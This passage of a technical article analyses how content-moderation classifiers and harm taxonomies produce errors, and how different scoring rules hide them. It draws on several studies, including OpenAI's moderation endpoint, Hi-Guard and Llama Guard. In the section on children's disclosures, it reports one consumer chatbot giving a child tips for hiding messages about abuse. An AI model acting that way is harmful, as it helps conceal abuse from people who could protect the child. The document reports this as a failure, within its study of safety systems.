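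With a threshold of 0.3, the old model catches 80 threats and raises 120 false alarms. After the update, the same threshold catches only 45 threats, with 5 false alarms. At a threshold of 0.2, the new model catches 95 threats, with 155 false alarms. The new model separates threats from other messages better, but the developer gets the full benefit only after changing the threshold.

An update can also shift the scores of a parent and its child by different amounts. If the new model gives lower scores for hate but similar scores for threatening hate, more messages will have a positive child and a negative parent. Software that reads only the parent will then miss more threats, even if its code hasn't changed. A developer can check for this by running the same labelled messages through both models and comparing how often each of the four parent-child combinations occurs, along with recall and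 false alarms for each category. Requesting the dated model name instead of "latest" should leave time to do this before switching.

Developers have reported such changes, but only anecdotally. In *Moderations endpoint result is not flagged True as expected*, a user of the same forum describes an example that should have been flagged according to the documentation but no longer was. Its violence score was 0.298, and the reply suggested that regular updates to the endpoint might have caused the change. In *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, another developer had stopped relying on the endpoint's flags and blocked only messages that scored above 50% in some category. Someone who tested that developer's text found that the newer model flagged it but the older text model didn't.

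A single cutoff like this ignores differences between categories. It also discards a child score of 0.4 for threatening hate, even if the developer wants a person to read every message with a 40% chance of containing a threat.

### What have independent tests measured?

There appears to be no published independent test of the current endpoint that reports accuracy by subcategory, and no measured rate of contradictions between parent categories and their subcategories. The available tests mostly measure broader decisions.

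*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, with more than five million queries. The services often relied on words for identity groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All five missed too much implicit hate, which avoids such words, although OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better. These misses matter for any software that checks the hate subcategory only when the parent category is flagged, but the audit doesn't show whether the threatening-hate score would have caught some of the same messages.

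*A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) tested the current OpenAI model on Moroccan Arabic. It used the overall flag as its main decision, so its results, like ShieldGemma's overall scores, don't show whether the right category caught a message. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested a version from June 2024 on comments from German newspapers. Some of that version's 11 categories, such as self-harm, fell outside the study's definition of hate speech, and the overall flag can't separate these from hate.

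Merging categories can also remove the distinction between parent and subcategory. To compare moderation systems, *LionGuard 2* (2025) mapped their categories to its own taxonomy and assigned both "sexual" and "sexual/minors" to the same severe level of sexual content. A text flagged only as "sexual" would therefore get the same label as one flagged only as "sexual/minors".

The closest measured parallel comes from advertising. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) examined services that rate news articles so that advertisers can avoid unsuitable ones. One service, DV, has an aggregate category for severe content, which it applied to every article it rated high risk for alcohol or profanity, but to none of the seven it rated high risk for adult and sexual content. An advertiser who checked only the aggregate category would have missed all seven. These results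 can't be used to estimate a disagreement rate for OpenAI, whose overall flag includes every category by definition, but they show that broad and narrow labels can disagree in a commercial system.

A developer can measure contradictions on OpenAI's endpoint without labelling any messages, by logging the parent's and child's flags together. The choice of denominator matters because the severe subcategories are rare. Suppose the endpoint flags 40 of 100,000 messages as threatening hate, and 10 of those 40 are not flagged as hate. The contradictions make up 0.01% of all messages but 25% of those flagged as threatening hate. A person would need to read only the 10 contradictory messages to find out whether each was a missed case of hate or a false positive for threatening hate.

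## Do errors arise in detecting harm, in naming it, or in the taxonomy?

A moderation system can fail on the Ardan message in three ways. It can classify the message as harmless, which is a detection error. It can flag the message but label it profanity, which is a naming error. Or the taxonomy may have two equally good labels for the message, or none, so that no answer is clearly right. These failures can produce the same output. A "safe" verdict may mean that the model detected no harm, or that it detected harm but could not assign a category.

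### Hi-Guard filters first and names later

*Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025; accepted at the data-mining conference KDD 2026) describes Hi-Guard, a system built with the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu that uses one model to detect harm and another to name it. A 2-billion-parameter model first labels each post "safe" or "risky" based on its text and images. A 7-billion-parameter model then processes the risky posts and assigns each one either a four-level path or "No Risk". One path runs from "Minor" through "Inappropriate Behavior Involving Minors" and "Delinquent Social Atmosphere" to "Underage Drinking".

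The decision rule is short:

- If the filter answers "safe", the final label is "safe".
- If the filter answers "risky", the final label is whatever the larger model chooses.

The larger model can correct the filter's false alarms by labeling them "No Risk", but it never receives the harmful posts that the filter misses.

The larger model writes all four levels of the path in one answer, with the definitions for every level in its prompt, so the levels are not gates of this kind. For example, a clear sign of underage drinking can influence the model's choice at the top level.

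Those definitions go only to the larger model, while the filter receives only the post. If Xiaohongshu adds a rule, the larger model can apply it immediately, but the filter keeps using what it learned in training. A post that breaks only the new rule therefore reaches the larger model only if it resembles older violations closely enough for the filter to pass it on.

### A reward that punishes near misses

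Li and colleagues trained the larger model by reinforcement learning. It wrote four answers for each post, and training favoured the answers that scored above the group's average. At each level l of the path, a correct choice scores 1, a sibling of the correct category scores −2^(l−1), and any other choice scores 0. The accuracy reward is the average of these scores over the four levels.

| First wrong choice | Rewards by level | Average |
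|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Level 1 (domain) | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25 |
| Level 2 (topic) | 1, −2, 0, 0 | −0.25 |
| Level 3 (subtype) | 1, 1, −4, 0 | −0.50 |
| Level 4 (behaviour) | 1, 1, 1, −8 | −1.25 |

Hierarchical precision and recall give partial credit for a near miss, but this reward penalises near misses most heavily. Li and colleagues chose it because most of the mistakes they wanted to remove were confusions between neighbouring categories, such as "excessive adultification of minors" and "inappropriate attire for minors".

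The reward can favour an answer in an entirely wrong domain over the model's best guess. If the model is sure of the subtype but gives its best guess at the behaviour a probability of p, naming that behaviour scores p − 1.25(1 − p) on average. An answer in the wrong domain always scores −0.25, which is higher when p is below about 0.44. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this, since Li and colleagues report that most of its errors were still between siblings or close neighbours.

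Confusing safe and risky content, in either direction, scores −1.25, the same as naming the wrong behaviour under the right subtype. This scoring can even favour missing a violation. Suppose a post has a 40% chance of being safe and a 30% chance of belonging to each of two sibling behaviours, and a correct "No Risk" scores 1. Naming either behaviour scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 1.25 = −0.575 on average, and "No Risk" scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 1.25 = −0.35. "No Risk" therefore has the higher expected reward, even though the post has a 60% chance of being harmful.

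A reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any wrong one would also favour "No Risk" here. The problem comes from listing "safe" alongside many narrow harm categories. Uncertainty about which category applies splits the probability of harm among them but leaves the probability of "safe" undivided.

### What did the filter and the hierarchy change?

Li and colleagues tested Hi-Guard on 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 were risky and belonged to 20 categories that the model had seen in training. They ran the larger model alone and behind the filter, with flat labels and with four-level paths. The prompt included the platform's definitions in all the designs below.

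| Design | Precision | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone, flat labels | 47.8% | 78.0% | 25% |
| Larger model alone, paths | 53.7% | 76.6% | 20% |
| Larger model alone, paths and sibling reward | 52.5% | 79.4% | 18% |
| With filter, flat labels | 55.9% | 78.7% | 14% |
| With filter, paths | 60.5% | 77.8% | 12% |
| With filter, paths and sibling reward | 59.3% | 80.5% | 12% |

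The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, assuming that every category had the same number of posts, which seems likely because the totals are round. The final design classified 8,652 of the 10,000 posts correctly (86.52%). About 1,609 of those were risky posts assigned to the right category, so about 7,043 of the 8,000 safe posts were classified correctly and about 957 were false alarms.

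Replacing flat labels with paths raised precision and slightly lowered recall, both with and without the filter. The sibling reward then brought recall back up and lowered precision by about a point. The sibling penalties may not have caused this, because the same change introduced the heavy penalty for confusing safe and risky posts.

The filter mainly reduced false alarms, as expected, since it gives the system a second chance to reject harmless posts. Over this test and another of 7,000 posts, it also cut the final design's running time from 2.06 hours to 0.85. If posts take similar time to process, the filter cleared more than half of them.

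### Do the filter's misses count in these scores?

Li and colleagues describe the filter as having high recall but don't report a figure. The decision rule implies that a risky post cleared by the filter counts as an error in the final scores. If so, the filter's average recall is at least as high as the final recall of 80.5%. But Li and colleagues never confirm that the scores include these misses, and one pattern in the results is hard to explain if they do.

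Recall was higher with the filter in all eight comparisons across both test sets, by about 13 to 23 posts each time. A filter in front of an unchanged model can only remove correct answers, so the filter alone cannot explain the gain. Li and colleagues may have trained the larger model differently for the two designs, so that it could specialise in posts the filter had passed, or the scores may leave out the posts that the filter cleared.

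The second test set included 14 categories that were absent from training. Recall was 59.4% with the filter and 57.8% without it, so there is no sign that the filter blocked unfamiliar harms, assuming that harms it missed were counted as errors in the recall figure.

Over ten days of live use on a 10% sample of content, Hi-Guard had 85.1% accuracy, 51.1% average precision and 79.1% recall. It cut the share of posts that people reviewed by 56%, to 0.24%. An accuracy of 85.1% implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 13% to 15% if no more than a fifth of the posts were risky. That rate would be unworkable across a whole platform, so the figures probably describe only the posts that reach Hi-Guard.

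Hi-Guard comes late in Xiaohongshu's pipeline. Keyword matching, image recognition and models that each detect a single risk handle the easier cases first, and about 20% of the remaining content is typically risky. Any harmful content that those earlier steps cleared would be missing from the 79.1%. Li and colleagues also don't explain how they established the true labels of posts that no moderator reviewed.

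Recall in these tests is the share of risky posts put in the right category. In the main test, 19.5% of risky posts got either a "safe" label or the wrong path, and the published scores don't separate these two errors.

### Most errors on harmful text come out as "safe"

Cruz Filho and colleagues at least partly separate these sources of error. Besides testing Llama Guard 3, they used its 8-billion-parameter version as a "teacher" to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained small "student" models to reproduce those labels. The students ranged from a word-counting classifier to a language model with half a billion parameters. The test set had 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, with labels that did not come from the teacher.

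| Model | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 1,520 (26.4%) | 29 (4.8%) |
| Qwen2.5 student, 0.5 billion | 1,683 (29.2%) | 23 (3.8%) |
| DistilBERT student, 66 million | 1,319 (22.9%) | 62 (10.3%) |

These counts ignore the category, so a harmful prompt with the wrong label still counts as caught. By this measure, the gate's recall for Llama Guard 3 is 73.6% on this benchmark. When Cruz Filho and colleagues broke the errors down by category, "safe" was the most common wrong answer, well ahead of any incorrect harm category. Models most often mislabeled hate and defamation as "safe", followed by illicit acts.

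DistilBERT scores each of the seven categories independently, with no gate, and labels a prompt "safe" only if no score reaches 0.5. It still missed more than a fifth of the harmful prompts. A flat design prevents one decision from blocking another, but it can't catch a harmful prompt that scores below the threshold in every category.

Some of these misses may be naming problems. Suppose a certain kind of prompt is always harmful, but annotators split such prompts 45%, 45% and 10% among three categories. A well-calibrated model would give those categories scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. None reaches 0.5, so the output is "safe", even though the scores together indicate that the prompt is harmful. Disagreement over the category causes the miss, as it does with the "No Risk" answer in Hi-Guard.

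### One category fails at every model size

The results for individual categories vary widely. These F1 scores come from the 1,176 test prompts with the most even mix of categories.

| Category | Prompts | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Qwen2.5 student | DistilBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
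| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

On the full benchmark, the harmful advice category scored much lower, with an F1 of roughly 0.20 and a recall near 0.14. Llama Guard 3 did as badly on it as a student model with 4 million parameters. Models mostly labelled these prompts "safe", or else "illicit acts". Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category's definition is at fault, because such different models fail in the same way.

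The harmful advice category extends an existing category for specialised medical, legal and financial advice to include any harm that takes the form of advice. A request for tips on laundering money could therefore count as harmful advice or as an illicit act. Cruz Filho and colleagues propose restricting the category to specialised advice and classifying advice on committing an act under the act itself.

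However, the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Every student learned from the same teacher, Llama Guard 3, so a blind spot in the teacher would reappear in all of them, whatever their size. Cruz Filho and colleagues acknowledge that the students are limited in this way, but they still count the shared failure as evidence about the definition.

The teacher model, Llama Guard 3, also never used the wider definition. It labelled the prompts with its own categories, and the researchers converted its code for specialised advice into "harmful advice". Llama Guard 3 had no code for the added part of that category, so it could only label a request for money-laundering tips as "safe" or give it another code, such as non-violent crime. These are the two errors the study found.

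The taxonomy is still a likely cause because the training and test labels followed different definitions, though the wider definition may still be learnable. The researchers also converted the test labels from other datasets' categories without checking them against human judgment, and a faulty conversion would produce the same failure in every model.

### SafeAtlas-VL finds harm more easily than it names it

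In the distillation study, detection was the larger problem on harmful text. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse for most of its data. The researchers built a dataset of images, requests about those images and chatbot responses, with 15 harm categories. Their 8-billion-parameter guard model had an F1 of 95.4 out of 100 for detecting unsafe requests and 93.2 for unsafe responses, but only 73.5 for images alone. It chose the correct category for 2,990 of 3,900 examples, or 76.7%.

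Not all of those 3,900 examples are harmful. Wang and colleagues rate safety on five levels, and the category test includes everything above the safest one. By their published counts, 1,000 of the examples are rated "safe leaning disputed", a level that their detection test counts as safe. They also assume in the category test that detection has succeeded, so the 76.7% measures only naming.

High detection scores are easier to achieve here than on an outside benchmark, because the training and test data came from the same process. On 11 outside tests, the model's average F1 was 81.2. Choosing among 15 categories is also harder than choosing among seven. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither gives a general ratio of missed to misnamed harms.

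The guard's accuracy varied widely between categories. The table lists three categories with high accuracy and three with low accuracy, with the total number of training examples for each across images, requests and responses.

| Category | Correct | Accuracy | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial practices | 259 of 293 | 88% | 73,300 |
| Defamation | 88 of 103 | 85% | 5,000 |
| Toxic content | 400 of 476 | 84% | 138,100 |
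| Influence operations | 85 of 130 | 65% | 35,500 |
| Trade and compliance | 99 of 160 | 62% | 42,600 |
| False beliefs | 60 of 114 | 53% | 23,800 |

A lack of training data doesn't explain this ranking. Defamation had the fewest examples of all 15 categories but one of the best results. "False beliefs" had almost five times as many and the worst result. That category combines radicalisation, fake science and historical revisionism, which have little in common, whereas defamation is a single, fairly narrow idea.

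The model's most common confusion was labelling "unfair" examples "toxic", which it did 26 times. It also labelled 25 examples of fraud or deception as violations of personal property, and it labelled 14 examples of false beliefs "unfair" and 13 "toxic". The two largest confusions account for only 51 of the 910 errors, so most errors were spread over many pairs of categories, with few in each.

Both of the large confusions occur where categories in the taxonomy overlap. The taxonomy puts hate speech under "toxic" but racism and religious discrimination under "unfair", so the Ardan message could go under either. It puts identity theft under violations of personal property and scams under fraud, although many scams involve a false identity.

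Some categories overlap in the wording used to build the dataset. Wang and colleagues matched each image to the most similar of more than 8,480 short descriptions and gave it that description's category. "An image of illegal drug production" appears under both illegal activities and a category for misleading public information. "An image of unauthorized surveillance cameras" appears under both influence operations and privacy. If an image best matches one of these descriptions, its similarity score is the same for both categories and cannot determine which one applies.

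The researchers checked 4,500 items by hand and judged 94.3% consistent with their assigned category. They did not check whether another category fitted equally well. An item with two good labels would therefore pass, but a model that chose the other label would still be marked wrong in the test.

### When a harm has two parents

In a strict tree, every category has one parent, but many harms fit under two. OpenAI's "hate/threatening" category covers hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the targeted group. It is a kind of hate and, on most readings, also a kind of violence, but OpenAI places it only under hate.

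This placement matters if a developer puts gates in front of the child categories. Suppose a gate for hate and a gate for violence each let through 80% of threatening hate. The child step's maximum recall then depends on which gates content must pass to reach it.

| Rule for reaching "threatening hate" | Share that gets through, if the gates' misses are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
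| The hate gate must open | 80% | 80% |
| Either gate must open | 96% | 80% to 100% |
| Both gates must open | 64% | 60% to 80% |

The Ardan message, with a hate score of 0.4 and a threat score of 0.9, reaches the child step only if passing either gate is enough and the violence gate detects threats. That rule also sends every false alarm from both gates to the child step. Requiring a message to pass both gates seems closer to the definition, because threatening hate should be both hateful and violent, but it misses the most real cases.

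A classifier that follows only one branch can instead get no credit for a defensible label. If it chooses "violence" and then "threats" for the Ardan message, a reader would probably accept the answer. But if the reference label is "threatening hate" under "hate", the predicted and true paths have no category in common, so hierarchical precision and recall are both zero for that message, as they would be if the classifier had chosen "sexual content".

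### When a modifier becomes a category

If a taxonomy lists "money laundering" and "advice" as sibling categories, a request for money-laundering tips belongs to both, because the first describes the crime and the second describes the form of the message. A system that allows only one label must then omit a correct one.

Inconsistent labeling limits accuracy however capable the model is. Suppose 100 requests look alike to any careful reader, and annotators file 60 under illicit acts and 40 under harmful advice for no consistent reason. Because nothing in the text predicts which label an annotator chose, the best any model can do is answer "illicit acts" every time. It will be right for 60 of the requests, and its recall for harmful advice on this group will be zero.

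"Threatening" is also a modifier. OpenAI attaches it separately to hate and to harassment, so the labels still show the kind of abuse, but this creates two similar child categories with different parents.

Severity is another modifier, and some taxonomies put it at the top. *BLM-Guard* (2026) presents a dataset of short video advertisements labeled at three levels. The top level is high, medium or low severity, the next is a scenario such as false marketing, and the last is a specific violation such as exaggerated income claims. A classifier that followed this order would have to judge how serious a violation was before deciding what it was. If it rated an exaggerated income claim as medium instead of high, its path through the taxonomy would be wrong from the first step, even if it named the violation correctly.

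### When a harm has no category

If a taxonomy has no category for a harm, the system's own scores can't show that it missed that harm. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, audited 17 safety taxonomies, benchmarks and policies, including those of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. They looked for a category covering a child telling a chatbot that someone is hurting them.

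The 17 schemes have 174 categories, of which 144 had definitions clear enough to classify.

| What the definition describes | Categories |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 104 |
| The user's intent | 25 |
| The user's own situation, or an effect on the user | 15 |

Of the 15 categories about the user, ten concern harm from the AI system, such as emotional dependency. One concerns harm users might do to themselves, two concern personal information they disclose, and two don't specify a source. None concerns harm inflicted by another person. Child abuse appears often, but as content to prohibit. Even the KORA benchmark's category "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability" covers content that excuses or normalises such conditions, not a child's report of them.

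Egal and Taskin's coding required judgment. They treat OpenAI's category for self-harm intent as describing the user but a similar NVIDIA category as describing output, although its definition includes expressions of intent to self-harm. Reclassifying the NVIDIA category as describing the user would change the totals but not the main finding, because it also concerns harm to oneself. Of the 30 categories they couldn't classify, 26 have no published definition, so they can't rule out that one of those covers disclosures in practice.

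"Safe" is the correct label for a disclosure of this kind under most of these taxonomies, so a model that noticed the disclosure would score no higher on tests based on them. A message that describes being hit might still trigger OpenAI's violence category, which covers depictions of violence. But software usually blocks or filters what a classifier flags, and Egal and Taskin warn that suppressing the child's message would make matters worse.

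They also tested six consumer chatbots with five invented conversations in August 2026. In one, a child asking for homework help mentions having stayed outside until one in the morning because of a parent's partner. None of the six treated this as a safety concern. In another, a child reports that a friend's father pulls her hair and asks how to keep it secret. All six recognised the harm, though one also gave tips for hiding messages. Only one other of the 30 responses recognised a safety concern and offered a concrete source of help.

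Egal and Taskin attribute the failures to the missing category, but the experiment can't establish this. It tested chatbots rather than guard models, and a chatbot's replies depend on much more than a moderation taxonomy. The children's hints were also subtle, so the chatbots might have missed them even with a suitable category. The audit is better evidence for the narrower point that current taxonomies give no standard way to measure such failures.

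### Are the definitions or the models to blame?

Keeping the model fixed while changing the definitions in its prompt can help locate the source of errors. Li and colleagues did this by adding the platform's rules to the larger model's prompt, before they introduced the four-level paths. On familiar categories, recall rose from 72.5% to 78.0% without the filter and from 73.4% to 78.7% with it. On unfamiliar categories, recall rose by less than one point in either design, although precision improved. Missing definitions therefore caused some of the errors, but supplying them did little to help the model find unfamiliar kinds of harm.

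That experiment tested access to definitions, not their quality. To test quality, researchers would have to rewrite an ambiguous definition, relabel the data and train the same model again. Cruz Filho and colleagues recommend rewriting the definition of harmful advice but haven't tried it.

The results for hate and defamation suggest that the errors come from the models. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 0.634 on this category and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.513. Both were tested with the same taxonomy and prompts, so the definition can't explain the gap. Llama Guard 3 also has codes for both hate and defamation, so it had a suitable label, which it lacked for the added part of harmful advice.

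Training can also teach a model a boundary that the definitions leave unclear. After training on data similar to the test set, ShieldGemma separated hate speech from harassment far better than GPT-4 did with the same kind of prompt. Overlapping categories therefore don't make errors inevitable if annotators resolve the overlap consistently, but if they don't, more training only teaches the model their inconsistency.

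For SafeAtlas-VL, the definitions and labels seem the more likely cause of the errors. Accuracy didn't follow the amount of training data, and the largest confusions matched overlaps in the taxonomy. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, reached 73.3% on the same category test, close to the specialised guard's 76.7%. The comparison isn't independent, since GPT-5.4 had helped to label the images. Two models can also have similar overall accuracy but make different mistakes, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often these two were wrong on the same examples.

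Agreement among people would be a more direct test. If several people independently apply the definitions and choose the same category but the model chooses another, the error is the model's, whereas if the people also disagree, the definition needs work. Neither Cruz Filho and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such agreement for their categories, so the argument that "harmful advice" and "false beliefs" are poorly defined rests on patterns in the models' errors.

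## Which errors do the usual test scores hide?

Researchers score moderation systems by at least eight rules, and each rule ignores some mistakes. A system can look good at naming harms because the test left out every harm the system missed, or look precise because the test ignored cases where the system confused one category with another.

### One result under eight scoring rules

Take an invented test with 100 harmful and 100 benign items. Each harmful item has one true category, a child in a two-level taxonomy.

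| | Flagged, right category | Flagged, wrong category | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful items | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 benign items | – | 10 | 90 |

Suppose 12 of the 20 misnamed harmful items have the right parent but the wrong child, and the other 8 have the wrong parent.

| Scoring rule | Result | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-or-unsafe verdict only | Recall 80/100 = 80%, precision 80/90 = 89% | Wrong categories |
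| Highest category score, used as the verdict | The same, if a flag means that some category passed its threshold | Wrong categories |
| One category against all other items | Recall 60/100 = 60%, precision 60/90 = 67% | Whether the system missed an item or misnamed it |
| One category against benign items only | Recall 60/100 = 60%, precision 60/70 = 86% | False alarms on other kinds of harm |
| Category accuracy among flagged harmful items | 60/80 = 75% | The 20 missed items and the 10 false alarms |
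| Child accuracy when the true parent is given | 82/100 = 82% (an extra assumption) | Every mistake above the child level |
| End-to-end accuracy | 60/100 = 60% on harmful items, 150/200 = 75% on all items | Which step failed |
| Hierarchical precision and recall | 132/180 = 73% and 132/200 = 66% | How many items are completely right |

The two one-category rows add up the counts for all categories. If a system labels a hateful message a threat, the mistake counts as a false alarm when the test for threats includes all other items. When the test includes only threats and benign items, that message isn't in it, so the mistake doesn't lower precision. The ShieldGemma team reported that GPT-4 tends to label hate speech as harassment, which would not lower its precision for harassment in a test that included only harassment and benign items.

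The benign-only rule can still be fairer if annotators recorded only one label per item. If the Ardan message is labelled only as hate, and a system correctly calls it a threat as well, the stricter rule counts the threat label as a false alarm. Inan and colleagues used the stricter rule for Llama Guard's category scores.

Category accuracy among flagged items can rise when detection gets worse. If a developer raises the threshold until the system flags only the 40 clearest harmful items, and the system categorizes 36 of them correctly, category accuracy rises from 75% to 90% while end-to-end recall falls from 60% to 36%. Including the 10 flagged benign items in the denominator as errors would lower the original 75% to 67%. SafeAtlas-VL's 76.7% category accuracy also leaves out detection errors.

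To measure child accuracy with the true parent given, the tester supplies the correct parent for all 100 harmful items, including the 20 the system had missed. If the system then chooses the right child for 82, it scores 22 points above the end-to-end result, and mistakes at earlier steps account for that difference.

End-to-end accuracy includes errors from both detection and naming but doesn't show which stage caused them. Suppose one system flags 80 of 100 harmful items and names 60 of them correctly, while a second flags only 60 and names them all correctly. Both score 60% on harmful items, but the first needs better detection and naming, while the second needs only better detection. Publishing safe-or-unsafe recall next to end-to-end recall would show the difference, with 80% and 60% for the first system and 60% and 60% for the second.

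The hierarchical scores give half credit to the 12 items with the right parent but the wrong child. Each correct item matches two labels and each of these 12 matches one, for a total of 132 matches. The system assigned 180 labels to its 90 flagged items, and the 100 harmful items have 200 true labels. Partial credit makes sense if the parent category decides which team reviews an item, but less sense if the child category triggers an urgent response to a threat.

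### OffensEval 2019: three levels, three separate tests

*SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of OffensEval, the competition based on the OLID tweets. The second and third sub-tasks each tested systems only on tweets that annotators had labelled positive at the level above.

| Sub-task | Test tweets | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not | 860 | 0.829 |
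| Targeted or untargeted | 240, all offensive | 0.755 |
| Individual, group or other target | 213, all targeted | 0.660 |

The published baseline scores are consistent with these sizes. If 213 of the 240 tweets are targeted, labelling every tweet "targeted" gives a macro-F1 of 0.47, which matches the published score.

The lower-level scores therefore leave out the first step's false alarms as well as its misses. If a cascade's first step wrongly flagged 62 of the 620 inoffensive tweets, none of those 62 would appear in the second or third test.

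The team jhan014, which used a keyword filter, placed 76th in the first sub-task but won the second. UM-IU@LING placed third in the first and last in the second. Zampieri and colleagues also ranked teams by their average place over the three sub-tasks, but that average doesn't show whether a team classified any given tweet correctly at all three steps.

Separate tests are useful because they isolate the difficulty of each decision and let a team enter one sub-task without building a system for the others. But they measure something different from the end-to-end test by Ren and colleagues.

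The second sub-task also had only 27 untargeted tweets. A system that found 14 of them and wrongly labelled 10 targeted tweets as untargeted would have a macro-F1 of about 0.748. Finding one more would raise the score to 0.763, a gain almost as large as the gap between first and second place. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) reports that the next edition used larger test sets for every sub-task. Larger sets make such scores more stable, but a test that starts from correct parent labels still leaves out the first step's mistakes.

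### Do newer hierarchical models beat simple baselines?

Which errors stay hidden can depend on the score. In *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification*, Plaud, Labeau and colleagues (2024) compared methods that all used the same BERT text encoder on four datasets, none of which concerns harm. The simplest baseline treated each category as a separate yes-or-no decision and ignored the tree. Three newer models, HBGL, HGCLR and HITIN, used the tree during training.

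Recent work had mostly applied a threshold of 0.5 to every category and computed ordinary F1. Plaud and colleagues added hierarchical F1, the harmonic mean of hierarchical precision and recall. They also measured the area under the hierarchical precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 can lower the expected hierarchical F1 even if the classifier's probabilities are perfect. Suppose a message has a 40% chance of being threatening hate, a 20% chance of being derogatory hate and a 40% chance of belonging to the violence branch. Only "hate", at 60%, passes the threshold. Predicting "hate" alone scores ⅔ if the message is hate and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.40. Also predicting "threatening hate" scores 1 if the message is threatening hate and ½ if it is derogatory hate, so the expected score rises to 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × ½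 = 0.50.

The table compares the simple baseline with whichever of the three newer models did best on each measure. All scores are out of 100.

| Dataset | Macro-F1 at 0.5, baseline | Macro-F1 at 0.5, best newer model | Hierarchical area, baseline | Hierarchical area, best newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia abstracts, six levels | 45.6 | 51.7 | 89.2 | 90.7 |
| Research abstracts, two levels | 81.2 | 81.9 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
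| News stories, four levels | 66.5 | 70.2 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Book descriptions, four levels | 62.3 | 65.9 | 90.3 | 90.1 |

A newer model had the highest macro-F1 on every dataset, but the baseline matched or slightly beat the newer models on hierarchical area in three of the four. For book descriptions, HBGL had the highest macro-F1 of any method and the lowest hierarchical area.

The newer models may still have advantages. HBGL's high macro-F1 may reflect strong performance on rare categories, which are often the most serious ones in moderation.

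On the Wikipedia data, a fairly simple method from Plaud and colleagues performed best, scoring 54.4 on macro-F1 and 91.0 on the hierarchical area. It estimates the probability of each child category given its parent, multiplies these probabilities down the path and adjusts for rare categories. When Plaud and colleagues cut the tree to two levels, about the depth of many harm taxonomies, the method lost its advantage, and the four methods they retested had areas between 94.7 and 94.8. But these datasets, like the product reviews that Yoshimura and Kashima used, contain no equivalent of harmless messages.

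Hierarchical F1 can also hide contradictions between a parent label and its child label. Suppose the Ardan message's true labels are "hate" and "threatening hate", and a system returns only "threatening hate". Ordinary F1 over both labels is 0.67. Hierarchical F1 is 1, because the formula adds any missing parents to the output before scoring it. A stricter version counts a child label only if the system also predicted its parents correctly, so this output scores zero. Plaud and colleagues left out the strict version because it did not change the overall ranking of methods.

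That choice matters more for an endpoint like OpenAI's. If a developer's software reads only the hate flag, the message gets through even when the hierarchical score is perfect. Plaud and colleagues proved that ordinary and hierarchical F1 are equal when every output is consistent, provided both are pooled over all labels or averaged over texts. A gap between the two scores is therefore a sign of inconsistent outputs.

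### Errors created by translating between taxonomies

Researchers compare systems with different categories by mapping every taxonomy onto a common one. A system can then lose points for an answer that is correct under its own categories. *LionGuard 2*, which presents a moderation classifier from Singapore's government technology agency, includes the full tables used to map the categories of both the guards and the benchmarks onto six: hateful, insults, sexual, violence, self-harm and misconduct.

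| Benchmark category and its translation | Llama Guard category and its translation | Score for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, "Hate Speech, Offensive Language" → insults | Hate → hateful | Miss for insults, false alarm for hateful |
| SORRY-Bench, "Libelous Words" → misconduct | Defamation → insults | Miss for misconduct, false alarm for insults |
| SimpleSafetyTests, "Physical Harm and Violence" → violence | Violent Crimes → violence and misconduct | Hit for violence, false alarm for misconduct |

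If BeaverTails contained the Ardan message under "Hate Speech, Offensive Language", Llama Guard could name hate correctly and get two errors for it.

This probably explains much of Llama Guard 4's very low score for insults on BeaverTails. Its F1 was 0.6 out of 100 for insults, compared with 67.0 for the safe-or-unsafe decision, while the five other systems with results for insults scored between 39 and 50. Defamation is the only Llama Guard category mapped to insults. Azure's single hate category is mapped to "insults or hate", so it could count as correct for either.

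The benchmark's mapping doesn't fully explain the result, because Llama Guard 4 also scored just 3.0 for insults on RabakBench, a Singaporean test that already uses the six categories. The more likely cause there is that Llama Guard's own taxonomy has no general category for insults about someone's looks or intelligence.

Mapping can also affect the safe-or-unsafe score. The comparison ignores predictions in categories with no counterpart among the six, such as privacy. If Llama Guard flags a harmful message only for privacy, the message counts as missed, even though the guard would have blocked it in use.

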